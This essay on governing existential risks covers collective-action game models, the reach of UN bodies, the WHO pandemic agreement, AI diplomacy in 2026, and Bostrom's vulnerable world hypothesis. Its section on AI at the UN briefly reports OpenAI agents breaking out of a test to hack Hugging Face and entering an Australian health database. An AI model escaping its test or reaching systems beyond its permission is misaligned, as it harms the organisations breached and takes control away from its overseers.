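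Lobbying explains some cases better than others. Anomaly (2009), reviewing a book on global public goods, suggests that the United States and Australia were reluctant to join the Kyoto Protocol partly because of pressure from energy firms that stood to lose most of their business. Vaccine research and a few more staff for a treaty face no comparable opposition, so the main problem there is probably a lack of organised support. Lobbying is likely to matter much more for limits on AI, which would cost some of the world's richest companies money.

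Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these causes contributes, but the cost of a policy gives some indication. When a cheap policy goes unfunded, disbelief and political incentives are the more likely explanation. Free riding becomes more plausible as the cost rises.

### Whose effort counts?

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the book Anomaly reviewed, the economist Scott Barrett sorts public goods by how many countries must contribute, from those that need only one willing country to those that need every country.

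| Type of public good | Who has to act | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One capable state, or a few | Deflecting an asteroid; inventing a vaccine |
| Weakest link | Every state, including the least able | Eradicating polio; preventing leaks of dangerous viruses |
| Aggregate effort | Most of the large states | Cutting carbon emissions |
| Mutual restraint | Every state able to do the dangerous thing | Not building biological weapons; not racing to build unsafe AI |

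Global public goods are easiest to provide when a single best effort is enough. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* considers an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity. It concludes that governments would certainly raise the money to deflect it, because the incentive is so strong. But Anomaly warns that leaders tend to provide too little of such goods, since each would rather another capable country paid. The temptation to leave the work to others is presumably greater when an impact is only possible.

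For a weakest-link good, spending more at home achieves little. Suppose each of 190 countries has a 99% chance of getting through a decade without a leak of some deadly virus. The chance that none has a leak is only 15% (0.99¹⁹⁰). If the 40 richest countries improve their own chances to 99.9%, that chance rises only to 21%. If they help the other 150 reach 99.9% as well, it rises to 83%. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for safe laboratories in poor ones. Anomaly similarly concludes from Barrett's book that weakest links give every nation a reason to support the stability and development of the others.

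Limiting climate change depends on countries' combined effort, so it can succeed without emissions cuts from Monaco and Montenegro but not without cuts from China or the United States. Each country's cuts help a little whatever others do, but each country would still prefer that others make the cuts.

Pandemics and AI each pose several kinds of collective problem. One country can invent a vaccine for everyone, but a leak anywhere can start a pandemic, and a ban on biological weapons requires restraint. Research that makes AI systems safer needs to succeed in only one place if its discoverers publish it. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists may depend on the most careless developer. A limit on how powerful AI systems may become would require restraint from every state able to exceed it. Bostrom thinks avoiding an arms race may require all states to join, because a single defector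 could cancel the benefit. He adds that some future dangers might require each state to monitor every significant group or individual in its territory.

A government may not want something that others call a public good. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating a worldwide ban on therapeutic cloning as a public good, because it is unclear how many people have any opinion about such cloning, let alone an informed one. Anomaly thinks the concept is useful for outcomes that everyone can readily see as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. Limits on AI may not meet that standard. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but a government that expects AI to cure diseases and cause no catastrophe won't see limits as a benefit, and would reject them even if every other country promised to comply.

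### A race between two states

Suppose states A and B can each race to build a powerful new technology or hold back. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each state. If only one races, it gains an advantage. If both race, neither gets ahead, and both end up worse off than if both had held back.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

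If B restrains itself, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation*, describes leaving the decision to each player as "fatal to the collective good" when they play only once.

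If racing by one or both states also creates a 10% chance of a disaster that would reduce each state's payoff by 20, each state's expected payoff falls by 2 in every outcome except mutual restraint.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A 3, B 3 | A −2, B 2 |
| A races | A 2, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

If B restrains itself, A now prefers to do the same, because racing alone yields only 2. Mutual restraint is therefore stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that stops while the other continues still faces the disaster and loses the race as well, which gives it −2 instead of −1. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same.

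How much trust A needs depends on the danger. Write *p* for the chance of disaster and *q* for A's confidence that B will restrain itself. If B does, A gains 20*p* − 1 by having restrained itself too. If B races, A loses 1 by having held back. Restraint is therefore A's better choice on average when *q* × (20*p* − 1) is greater than 1 − *q*, which simplifies to:

20 × *p* × *q* > 1

At a 10% chance of disaster, A must be more than 50% confident in B for cooperation to be the better choice. At 20%, A needs only 25% confidence. At 5% or below, racing is the better choice however much A trusts B. In this example, a greater danger reduces the trust that cooperation needs, but never to zero.

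Mutual restraint requires both states to believe in the danger. Suppose A thinks the chance of disaster is 10% and B thinks it is 1%. B values racing alone at 3.8 and mutual restraint at only 3, so it will race whatever A does. A can see this, and for A, racing is now worth −1 and holding back −2. A therefore races too, even though it believes the race has a 10% chance of disaster.

This problem grows with the number of developers. Shulman and Thornley note that, other things being equal, the developer who most underestimates the danger of an AI system is the most likely to deploy it. If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of seriously underestimating the danger, there is a 67% chance that at least one will.

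The numbers in the example are invented, and the result depends heavily on two of them. If a second racer adds more than five percentage points to the chance of disaster, each state does better to stop even when the other continues. This might be true if competition makes both sides cut corners on safety. But a state may regard its rival's victory as a disaster in itself. If losing the race were worth −50 instead of 0, before counting the shared danger, A would need to be more than 98% confident that B would hold back. Two governments could then agree completely about the technology's risk and still race because they fear each other.

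Real states also don't know exactly where the danger begins. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes experiments in which people cooperated fairly well to avoid crossing a known threshold for catastrophe, especially when they could talk and see what others did. When Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg made the threshold uncertain, the incentive to free ride returned and cooperation became unlikely.

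In a simple example, ten countries each lose 50 if their combined contributions fall short of what is needed to avoid catastrophe, and contributing costs each of them 10. If they know the required total is 100 and nine have already contributed 90, the last country will pay 10 to avoid losing 50. But if the required total is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150, its contribution lowers the chance of catastrophe by only ten percentage points. That reduction is worth 5 to the country, so it does better to keep its money, even though contributing would be worth 50 to all ten countries together.

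According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, such experiments suggest that groups may not act until the uncertainty falls to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value. Even a fairly precise warning did not guarantee that groups would avoid catastrophe, because they did not pay for the full margin of safety. Laboratory games played for small sums are only rough evidence about governments, but the result is a bad sign for AI, because nobody can say nearly that precisely how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous.

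Verification can help even when the states don't share a belief in the danger. In the first table, where there was no disaster to fear, a state that cheated would get 1 if inspectors caught it early enough for the other state to join the race, and 4 if they didn't. At a one in three chance of detection, cheating is worth 3 on average, the same as keeping the agreement, and any higher chance makes cheating the worse choice. Imperfect inspections could therefore be enough, but they would need to be fast, because catching a cheat is of little use if it already has an advantage that the other state can't overcome.

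## How far do existing international institutions cover existential risk?

Several international bodies each deal with part of existential risk, but nobody is responsible for the whole, and hardly any of these bodies can force a powerful state to act against its will. Coverage is best for civilian nuclear material, which inspectors check in most countries that have it. It is much worse for AI and engineered pandemics, the two dangers Toby Ord rates highest.

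| Body | Powers | Money and staff | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Can impose sanctions and authorise force; its decisions bind all UN members | No budget of its own; the UN's regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion | Strong, unless a permanent member objects |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects civilian nuclear material | Over €400 million a year; about 2,500 staff | Reports violations to the Security Council |
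| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans biological weapons | Roughly $2 million a year; four or five staff | No inspectors; members can complain to the Security Council |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Collects reports of outbreaks, declares emergencies, advises governments | About $4.2 billion for 2026–27; roughly 7,000 staff after recent cuts | Persuasion only |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Assess evidence and hold discussions | 40 experts, with support from UN staff | None |

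### The veto

A Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 members' votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) can veto it. When those five agree, the Council can do a great deal. In 1991 it forced Iraq to admit inspectors, who destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons. In 2004 it required every state, including those that had never joined the relevant treaties, to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists.

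All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have nuclear weapons, and the leading AI companies are American and Chinese, so the Council is weakest against the states that could do the most damage. A permanent member can also use its veto to end monitoring that the Council already has in place. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions, and for years a panel of experts tracked violations. Russia, by then accused of buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024.

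Nuclear inspections have a similar gap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 obliges members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material, such as fuel rods in Japan. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have no such duty, and no international body counts American or Russian warheads. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

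### A ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have no reliable way to find out whether other members obey it. The Soviet Union joined in 1975 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. In the 1990s negotiators drafted a protocol that would have required states to declare their relevant laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American biodefence and drug companies. The first objection had some merit, because equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a small laboratory is far easier to hide than a uranium plant. But states have not agreed on a better plan, and a quarter of a century later the Convention still has no inspections.

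A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. Most governments thought the accusation baseless, but a permanent member could also veto an investigation into a well-founded complaint against it.

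The WHO depends on cooperation in much the same way. Governments must report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but the WHO can't enter a country uninvited or punish one that fails to report. In June 2025 its advisers on the origins of COVID-19 reported that China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients. The United States, previously the WHO's largest donor, left in January 2026.

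### The pandemic agreement that nobody can sign yet

In May 2025, after more than three years of talks, WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement. Many wanted to avoid a repeat of the COVID-19 pandemic, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. The Agreement commits governments to improve disease surveillance and help poorer countries make their own medicines. It gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The United States took no part in the final negotiations. In CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, one expert suggests that its absence may have been for the best, given the American government's hostility to global public health work.

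Negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement left the hardest question, pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), to an annex. WHO has confirmed that members must adopt this annex before any country can sign the Agreement, which will take effect only after 60 countries ratify it.

Under the annex, a country that found a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and the virus's genetic sequence. In return, participating drug companies would give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produced during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. They would sell the other 80%.

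Poorer countries have a reason to insist on firm terms for sharing pathogen samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples abroad because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries now want anyone who receives a sample or genetic sequence to sign a binding contract on receipt. Countries with large drug industries have generally resisted because they think contracts would slow research when speed matters most.

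Members missed their first deadline in May 2026. They met that November for the ninth time since July 2025 and made progress on both halves of the exchange, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. They will hold three more rounds in early 2027. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new deadline. Even if they meet it, the Agreement probably won't take effect before 2028, eight years after COVID-19 spread around the world.

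The Agreement would help less against an engineered pandemic than against a natural one. Faster vaccines would be useful in both cases, but the exchange would also spread samples and sequences of dangerous viruses to more laboratories, which the WHO would have no power to inspect.

### Dangers that no body covers

No international law requires companies that sell custom-made DNA to check what their customers order, and rules on research that makes viruses more dangerous vary by country. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody can make such bacteria yet. No treaty forbids making them for research, although the Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making them as weapons.

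AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. A company can train a system more capable than any before it without notifying any international body or getting its permission. Nobody is responsible for feeding the world if smoke from a nuclear war or ash from a supervolcano ruins several harvests in a row. The UN's disaster office studies many hazards but can't require a government to reduce any of them. No official anywhere has a mandate to compare all the existential risks and identify those the world is neglecting.

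### What states promised in the Pact for the Future

Governments have at least acknowledged the problem. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly, where each of 193 members has one vote, adopted the Pact for the Future, which warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". The Pact, its 56 actions and its two annexes are not legally binding. One annex deals with digital technology. In the other, the Declaration on Future Generations, states promise to take account of the interests of people who don't yet exist, partly by making more use of science and forecasting.

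| Promise in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | The Assembly created both in August 2025 |
| Pursue a world free of nuclear weapons | The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals lapsed in February 2026 |
| Advance talks on autonomous weapons urgently | In November 2026 states gave themselves two more years |
| Make the Security Council more representative and discuss limits on the veto | The Council has the same permanent members with the same veto |

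States have kept their easiest promise, which was to create new forums for discussion. The Declaration on Future Generations gives nobody the right to complain on behalf of future people. States only took note of Secretary-General António Guterres's proposal for a special envoy for future generations. They will review progress during the UN General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

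### AI at the UN in 2026

In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Recent events had given leaders reason to discuss it. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health database.

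That same day the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* points out that members disagree about whether AI is a matter for the Council at all. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and hacking knowledge easier to get.

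Guterres had asked the Assembly the day before for a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump replied that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international bodies should stick to sharing good practice. He had rejected global governance of AI in the same chamber a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, so the summer's incidents had not changed the American position.

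China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Russia's representative argued instead that each state should decide its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by China's state news agency.

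National interest explains much of this. The United States leads in AI, so international limits would restrict its companies most. China could gain from rules that slowed the United States, and it can veto any binding Council decision it dislikes. The American case also rests on other arguments. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes a speech in which Kratsios said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." When the Assembly appointed the AI panel in February 2026, an American diplomat warned that authoritarian governments could use international bodies to promote surveillance, according to AP (2026). That worry is serious for anyone who counts a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

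The United States will still make narrow deals. In late September it agreed with China to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology. The agreement doesn't limit what either country may build.

### How three voting rules turn disagreement into inaction

The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every state, but the United States and China, the two AI superpowers, can each veto them. The General Assembly and its committees decide by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but their resolutions on a subject like AI are only recommendations.

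Such a majority may mean little, as a committee vote in November 2026 shows. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and supported the new panel and dialogue. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* adds that the draft called for wider access to the technology and warned against a few companies and countries monopolising it. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

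Reports differ on how many states abstained in the UN committee's vote on the AI governance draft. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47, while CNews and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* give 42. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it brings the total to 183 states, the same number recorded in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms.

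The vote on the draft does not show that 57 countries oppose UN work on AI. The Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members in February, when 117 states voted in favour. In November Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. Support fell from 117 votes to 79 within a year, apparently because of who had written the text and how. Kommersant reports that the full Assembly will consider the draft in December, but the text would not be binding even if approved.

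Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human control. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, are discussing them and decide by consensus. UN News (2025) reported that Guterres wanted a binding ban by 2026. In November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting treaty negotiations. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Activists blamed Russia and the United States.

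Under a consensus rule, states can agree only to what the least willing among them will accept. If each of the Convention's 128 parties had a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others, there would be a 72% chance that at least one did. The rule survives because powerful states would otherwise stay away. Supporters of a ban could negotiate their own treaty elsewhere, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s, but the countries most likely to build the weapons probably wouldn't join.

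### Why poorer countries see the risks differently

Governments with few computers and no leading AI company are more likely to worry about their countries missing out on AI than about AI escaping human control. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the Pact's digital annex, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries distrusted talk of AI safety. They asked whether it was a way to keep the technology from them, and feared another Non-Proliferation Treaty.

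The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is reasonable. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for the nuclear powers' promise to share civilian technology and work towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, the nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. The exchange proposed in the pandemic annex raises the same suspicion that poorer countries will do their part first and then be left waiting for what they were promised.

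Their demands in the AI debate follow from this. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked for help building their skills and a full part in making the rules, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next global dialogue.

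These governments do care about catastrophe. Dwan sees growing agreement across the old divide that safety needs discussing. A country without data centres would suffer as much as any other from extinction, though it has little say over the risk and expects few of the profits. The obvious offer is to combine limits with access, as the Montreal Protocol did when its members paid poorer countries to switch chemicals. This would be harder with AI, because a country that receives a powerful system could also misuse it.

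### Remedies short of world government

Negotiating without most countries would be the quickest way to reach an agreement. The United States and Russia hold nearly nine tenths of all nuclear warheads, and a deal on the most capable AI systems would need few countries besides the United States and China. Three governments negotiated the nuclear test ban of 1963 and then opened it to all countries. If only one of the two leading AI countries limits its systems, users may switch to the other's. Hugging Face told the Security Council that it had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because American tools were more restricted.

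But a deal between two rivals can collapse when their relations do, and everyone else has to live with its terms. Deals among a small group are also poorly suited to dangers that could start anywhere, such as a laboratory leak. They work best when the dangerous technology needs rare materials or enormous data centres, and it may not always need them.

States need less trust in one another to make an agreement when an agency can inspect for compliance. The IAEA shows that inspections can become routine across most of the world, and that an agency can improve. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a large nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that the Agency had missed, and its members then drew up a protocol giving it wider powers. With an existential danger, though, there might be no chance to improve an agency after its first failure.

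Inspection can fail when a state refuses to cooperate. North Korea expelled the Agency's inspectors in 2009 and went on testing bombs. In biology, inspectors would have to distinguish a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory that uses the same equipment. For AI, they would probably have to start with the data centres that train the largest systems, because these are hard to hide, while a finished model is easy to copy. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council for systems that would let states evaluate and verify AI capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

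Scientific panels are much cheaper and don't threaten any country's sovereignty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was founded in 1988 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). It published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, which lets them soften it but makes it harder to disown later. The AI panel will report every year, far more often than the climate panel publishes full assessments, and by September 2026 it had already described the July attack on Hugging Face.

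Climate policy is also the strongest reason not to expect much from a scientific panel, since emissions kept rising after the science was clear. Some states oppose even creating one, as France, Russia and Britain did in 2024 when they voted against a UN panel on the effects of nuclear war. A panel is most useful where governments honestly disagree about the danger, as they do over AI, and where its findings go to a body that can tighten the rules, as happened with the ozone layer.

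Amodei also suggested starting with agreements so narrow that every country could support them, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These can give officials practice working together and a text to build on later. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, proposed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. This might suit the new channel between the United States and China, because the two governments will need to agree on what counts as an incident before they can warn each other of one.

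However, a narrow agreement may add very little. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids developing biological weapons by any means, including AI, so Amodei's ban would matter only if it also required governments to check that companies' AI systems refuse to help. A narrow agreement may also never widen. The 1963 test ban drove testing underground, and governments took another 33 years to agree on a treaty against all nuclear tests, which has still not entered into force. The Montreal Protocol widened because its members had agreed in advance how to tighten it. An AI agreement with a similar clause could begin with incident reports and later add tests or limits. The United States and China would have to accept that clause at the start, before knowing what it might later require.

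## Would lasting safety need a world government?

Humanity could probably become much safer without a world government. Whether it could stay safe for thousands of years depends partly on whether some future technology will let a few people kill billions, which nobody knows. If one does, every country would have to stop everyone who tried, and a voluntary agreement would fail as soon as one country refused to join. That is the best argument for a world government. The best argument against it is that it could become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

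### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

He illustrates this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Other physicists would rediscover the method, so governments could not keep it secret for long, and they could not remove all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later some people would destroy cities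 out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what happened.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

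Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Most definitions would class such an event as a global catastrophe, as the forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* notes. He set the threshold below extinction because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent destruction on this scale.

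| Danger | Bostrom's example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Near-perfect policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking | Weapons that make a first strike safe | Strong global governance |
| Many people each do slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
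| An accident nobody foresaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution by everyone able to run it |

Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may be willing to cause mass destruction and impossible to deter. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. Halving their number would lower the risk by perhaps only 5–10%. This is because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, a range of roughly four powers of ten. Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely, and halving the number of dangerous people covers only about a third of one.

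That leaves stopping them in the act. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones, while software detects suspicious behaviour and alerts the police. Monitoring the whole world would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, at $140 per person. If a single malicious release of a virus could kill billions, some authority would have to make every country comply, even one whose constitution protected privacy.

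He also doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. A surveillance system takes years to build, and the warning might come only days or hours before an attack. But a system built in advance and left on standby would be available to any future government that wanted to use it against its own citizens.

### Which premises are in doubt?

Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. People sometimes misread the paper as a plan, as a comment on the critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* pointed out. Bostrom does not judge whether surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall. He claims only that the hypothesis is a reason to favour them, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

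Some people would almost certainly use such a weapon, since Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological ones. It is less certain that a black ball exists. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards anything like the easy nuclear bomb, and warns about the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. No civilisation has yet destroyed itself with its own invention, but that is weak evidence about future inventions.

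The premise that lesser measures would fail is also disputable. Bostrom suggests several, such as leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and improving air filters. He thinks they cover only some of the dangers and may work only for a time. However, if protection against engineered viruses improves faster than the means of making them, the worst case never arises. Bostrom also acknowledges that his urn metaphor makes every invention look like a complete surprise, whereas researchers can often tell in advance that a line of work is dangerous. Governments could therefore slow that work down and speed up the protective technology.

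Surveillance could even make some dangers worse. He notes that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Perfect policing inside each country would not stop countries from attacking one another.

### A civilisation that won't fight itself

Toby Ord makes a weaker claim, that bringing the risk very close to zero would require humanity to become united enough that it would never fight a war against itself. He told Wiblin that colonies on other planets would protect humanity from local disasters but not from a terrible ideology or a war that spread to all of them.

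War matters to him partly because it makes other dangers worse. He guessed that a war between great powers this century would lower humanity's chance of surviving the century by a percentage point or more. He described the number as made up, but it is far above his estimate for asteroids.

Ord's condition doesn't obviously require a world government. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but today hardly anyone in either country can imagine a fourth, even though each still has its own army. In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch called such groups of states "security communities" and found that they could form without a common government. Bostrom gives Finland and Sweden as an example of neighbours who would not be tempted to strike first even if it were safe.

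Nobody knows whether the United States, China and Russia could build the same relationship, or how long it would last if they did. A common enemy and an American military presence helped France and Germany. Even if war between states became unthinkable, a small group with a virus could still cause a disaster.

### When the idea was popular

People came closest to taking world government seriously just after the Second World War. In August 1946, 54% of Americans told Gallup that the United Nations should become a world government able to control the armed forces of every nation, including their own, and 24% disagreed. Albert Einstein wrote that he feared the tyranny of a world government but feared another war more. An American campaign group, the United World Federalists, formed in 1947 and soon had more than 40,000 members. By 1949, more than 100 members of the House of Representatives were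 sponsoring a resolution to make world federation a fundamental aim of American foreign policy.

The resolution never passed. Federalists disagreed among themselves about whether a world government should only prevent war or also deal with poverty and injustice. The Soviet Union denounced the idea as a cover for American domination, while anti-communists in the United States thought it disloyal. The Korean War began in June 1950, and the movement shrank rapidly. Its support seems to have been broad but shallow, like the later support for a nuclear freeze.

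Governments meanwhile negotiated over a world authority for atomic energy alone. During the war, two of America's leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they concluded that only international agreements could provide security. Their ideas led to a report in March 1946, shaped mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and then to the plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to a UN commission on 14 June. He told the members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

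| | American plan | Soviet proposal, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants and materials | A world authority would own or manage them | Each government would keep its own |
| Existing bombs | The United States would give them up in stages, once controls worked | Every state would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect |
| Punishing violations | No state could use a veto to escape | The Security Council would decide, with the veto |

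In *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Australia's foreign minister reported Baruch's list of offences, which ranged from illegally possessing a bomb to running a dangerous project without the authority's licence. Baruch said that punishment was central. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that the American press was almost uniformly favourable, but that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

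The Soviet Union objected partly to the order of the plan's steps. It would have had to open its territory to a foreign authority and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The American arsenal was tiny, but it was enough to worry a country that had none. Goldschmidt, a former head of the French nuclear commission's international work, put it at about half a dozen weapons in mid-1946 and two dozen by mid-1948, although later official counts are higher. The Soviet delegation later told the United Nations that the task of the UN Atomic Energy Commission had been to prohibit atomic weapons, as one part of a general reduction in arms.

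The veto was the other obstacle. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted its report, which included the veto ban, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said the plan violated the UN Charter (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Without a veto, the Soviets had to fear a majority friendly to Washington on every question, as the vote itself shows. They vetoed the plan in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

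Goldschmidt calls the failure a "tragedy of mutual distrust", which fits the assurance game, where both sides would cooperate if each could trust the other. That may be too generous, because the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. If they wanted a bomb whatever the terms, a fairer timetable would not have saved the plan. Either way, governments failed to create a world authority for one technology even when the public was frightened, only one country had the weapon and that country was offering to give it up.

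### Will states merge anyway?

Some scholars think a world government will come without anyone planning it. Bostrom uses a broader term, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he writes that this could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful AI, or a set of worldwide norms that effectively enforce themselves. He points to a long trend from hunting bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies, and suggests that it leads to a singleton.

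Wendt (2003) goes further, arguing in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that a world state will emerge, and guessing that it will do so within one or two centuries. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In his account, individuals and groups want recognition as equals with rights of their own, and they fight when others refuse it. With no authority above them, states are also exposed to wars that technology keeps making more destructive. He expects these pressures to lead states first to accept one another's right to exist, then to agree to defend one another, and finally to accept a common authority, because no weaker arrangement guarantees recognition permanently. National armies and local politics could survive under a world state.

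*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes the idea's return to mainstream scholarship, where some writers expect a formal world state and others expect a much looser system.

The number of independent political communities has fallen over the long run. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that there were about 600,000 in 1000 BC. Today there are fewer than 200 widely recognised states, so the number has halved about every 260 years on average. At that rate, the last two states would merge in about two thousand years, which is at least ten times as long as Wendt expects it to take.

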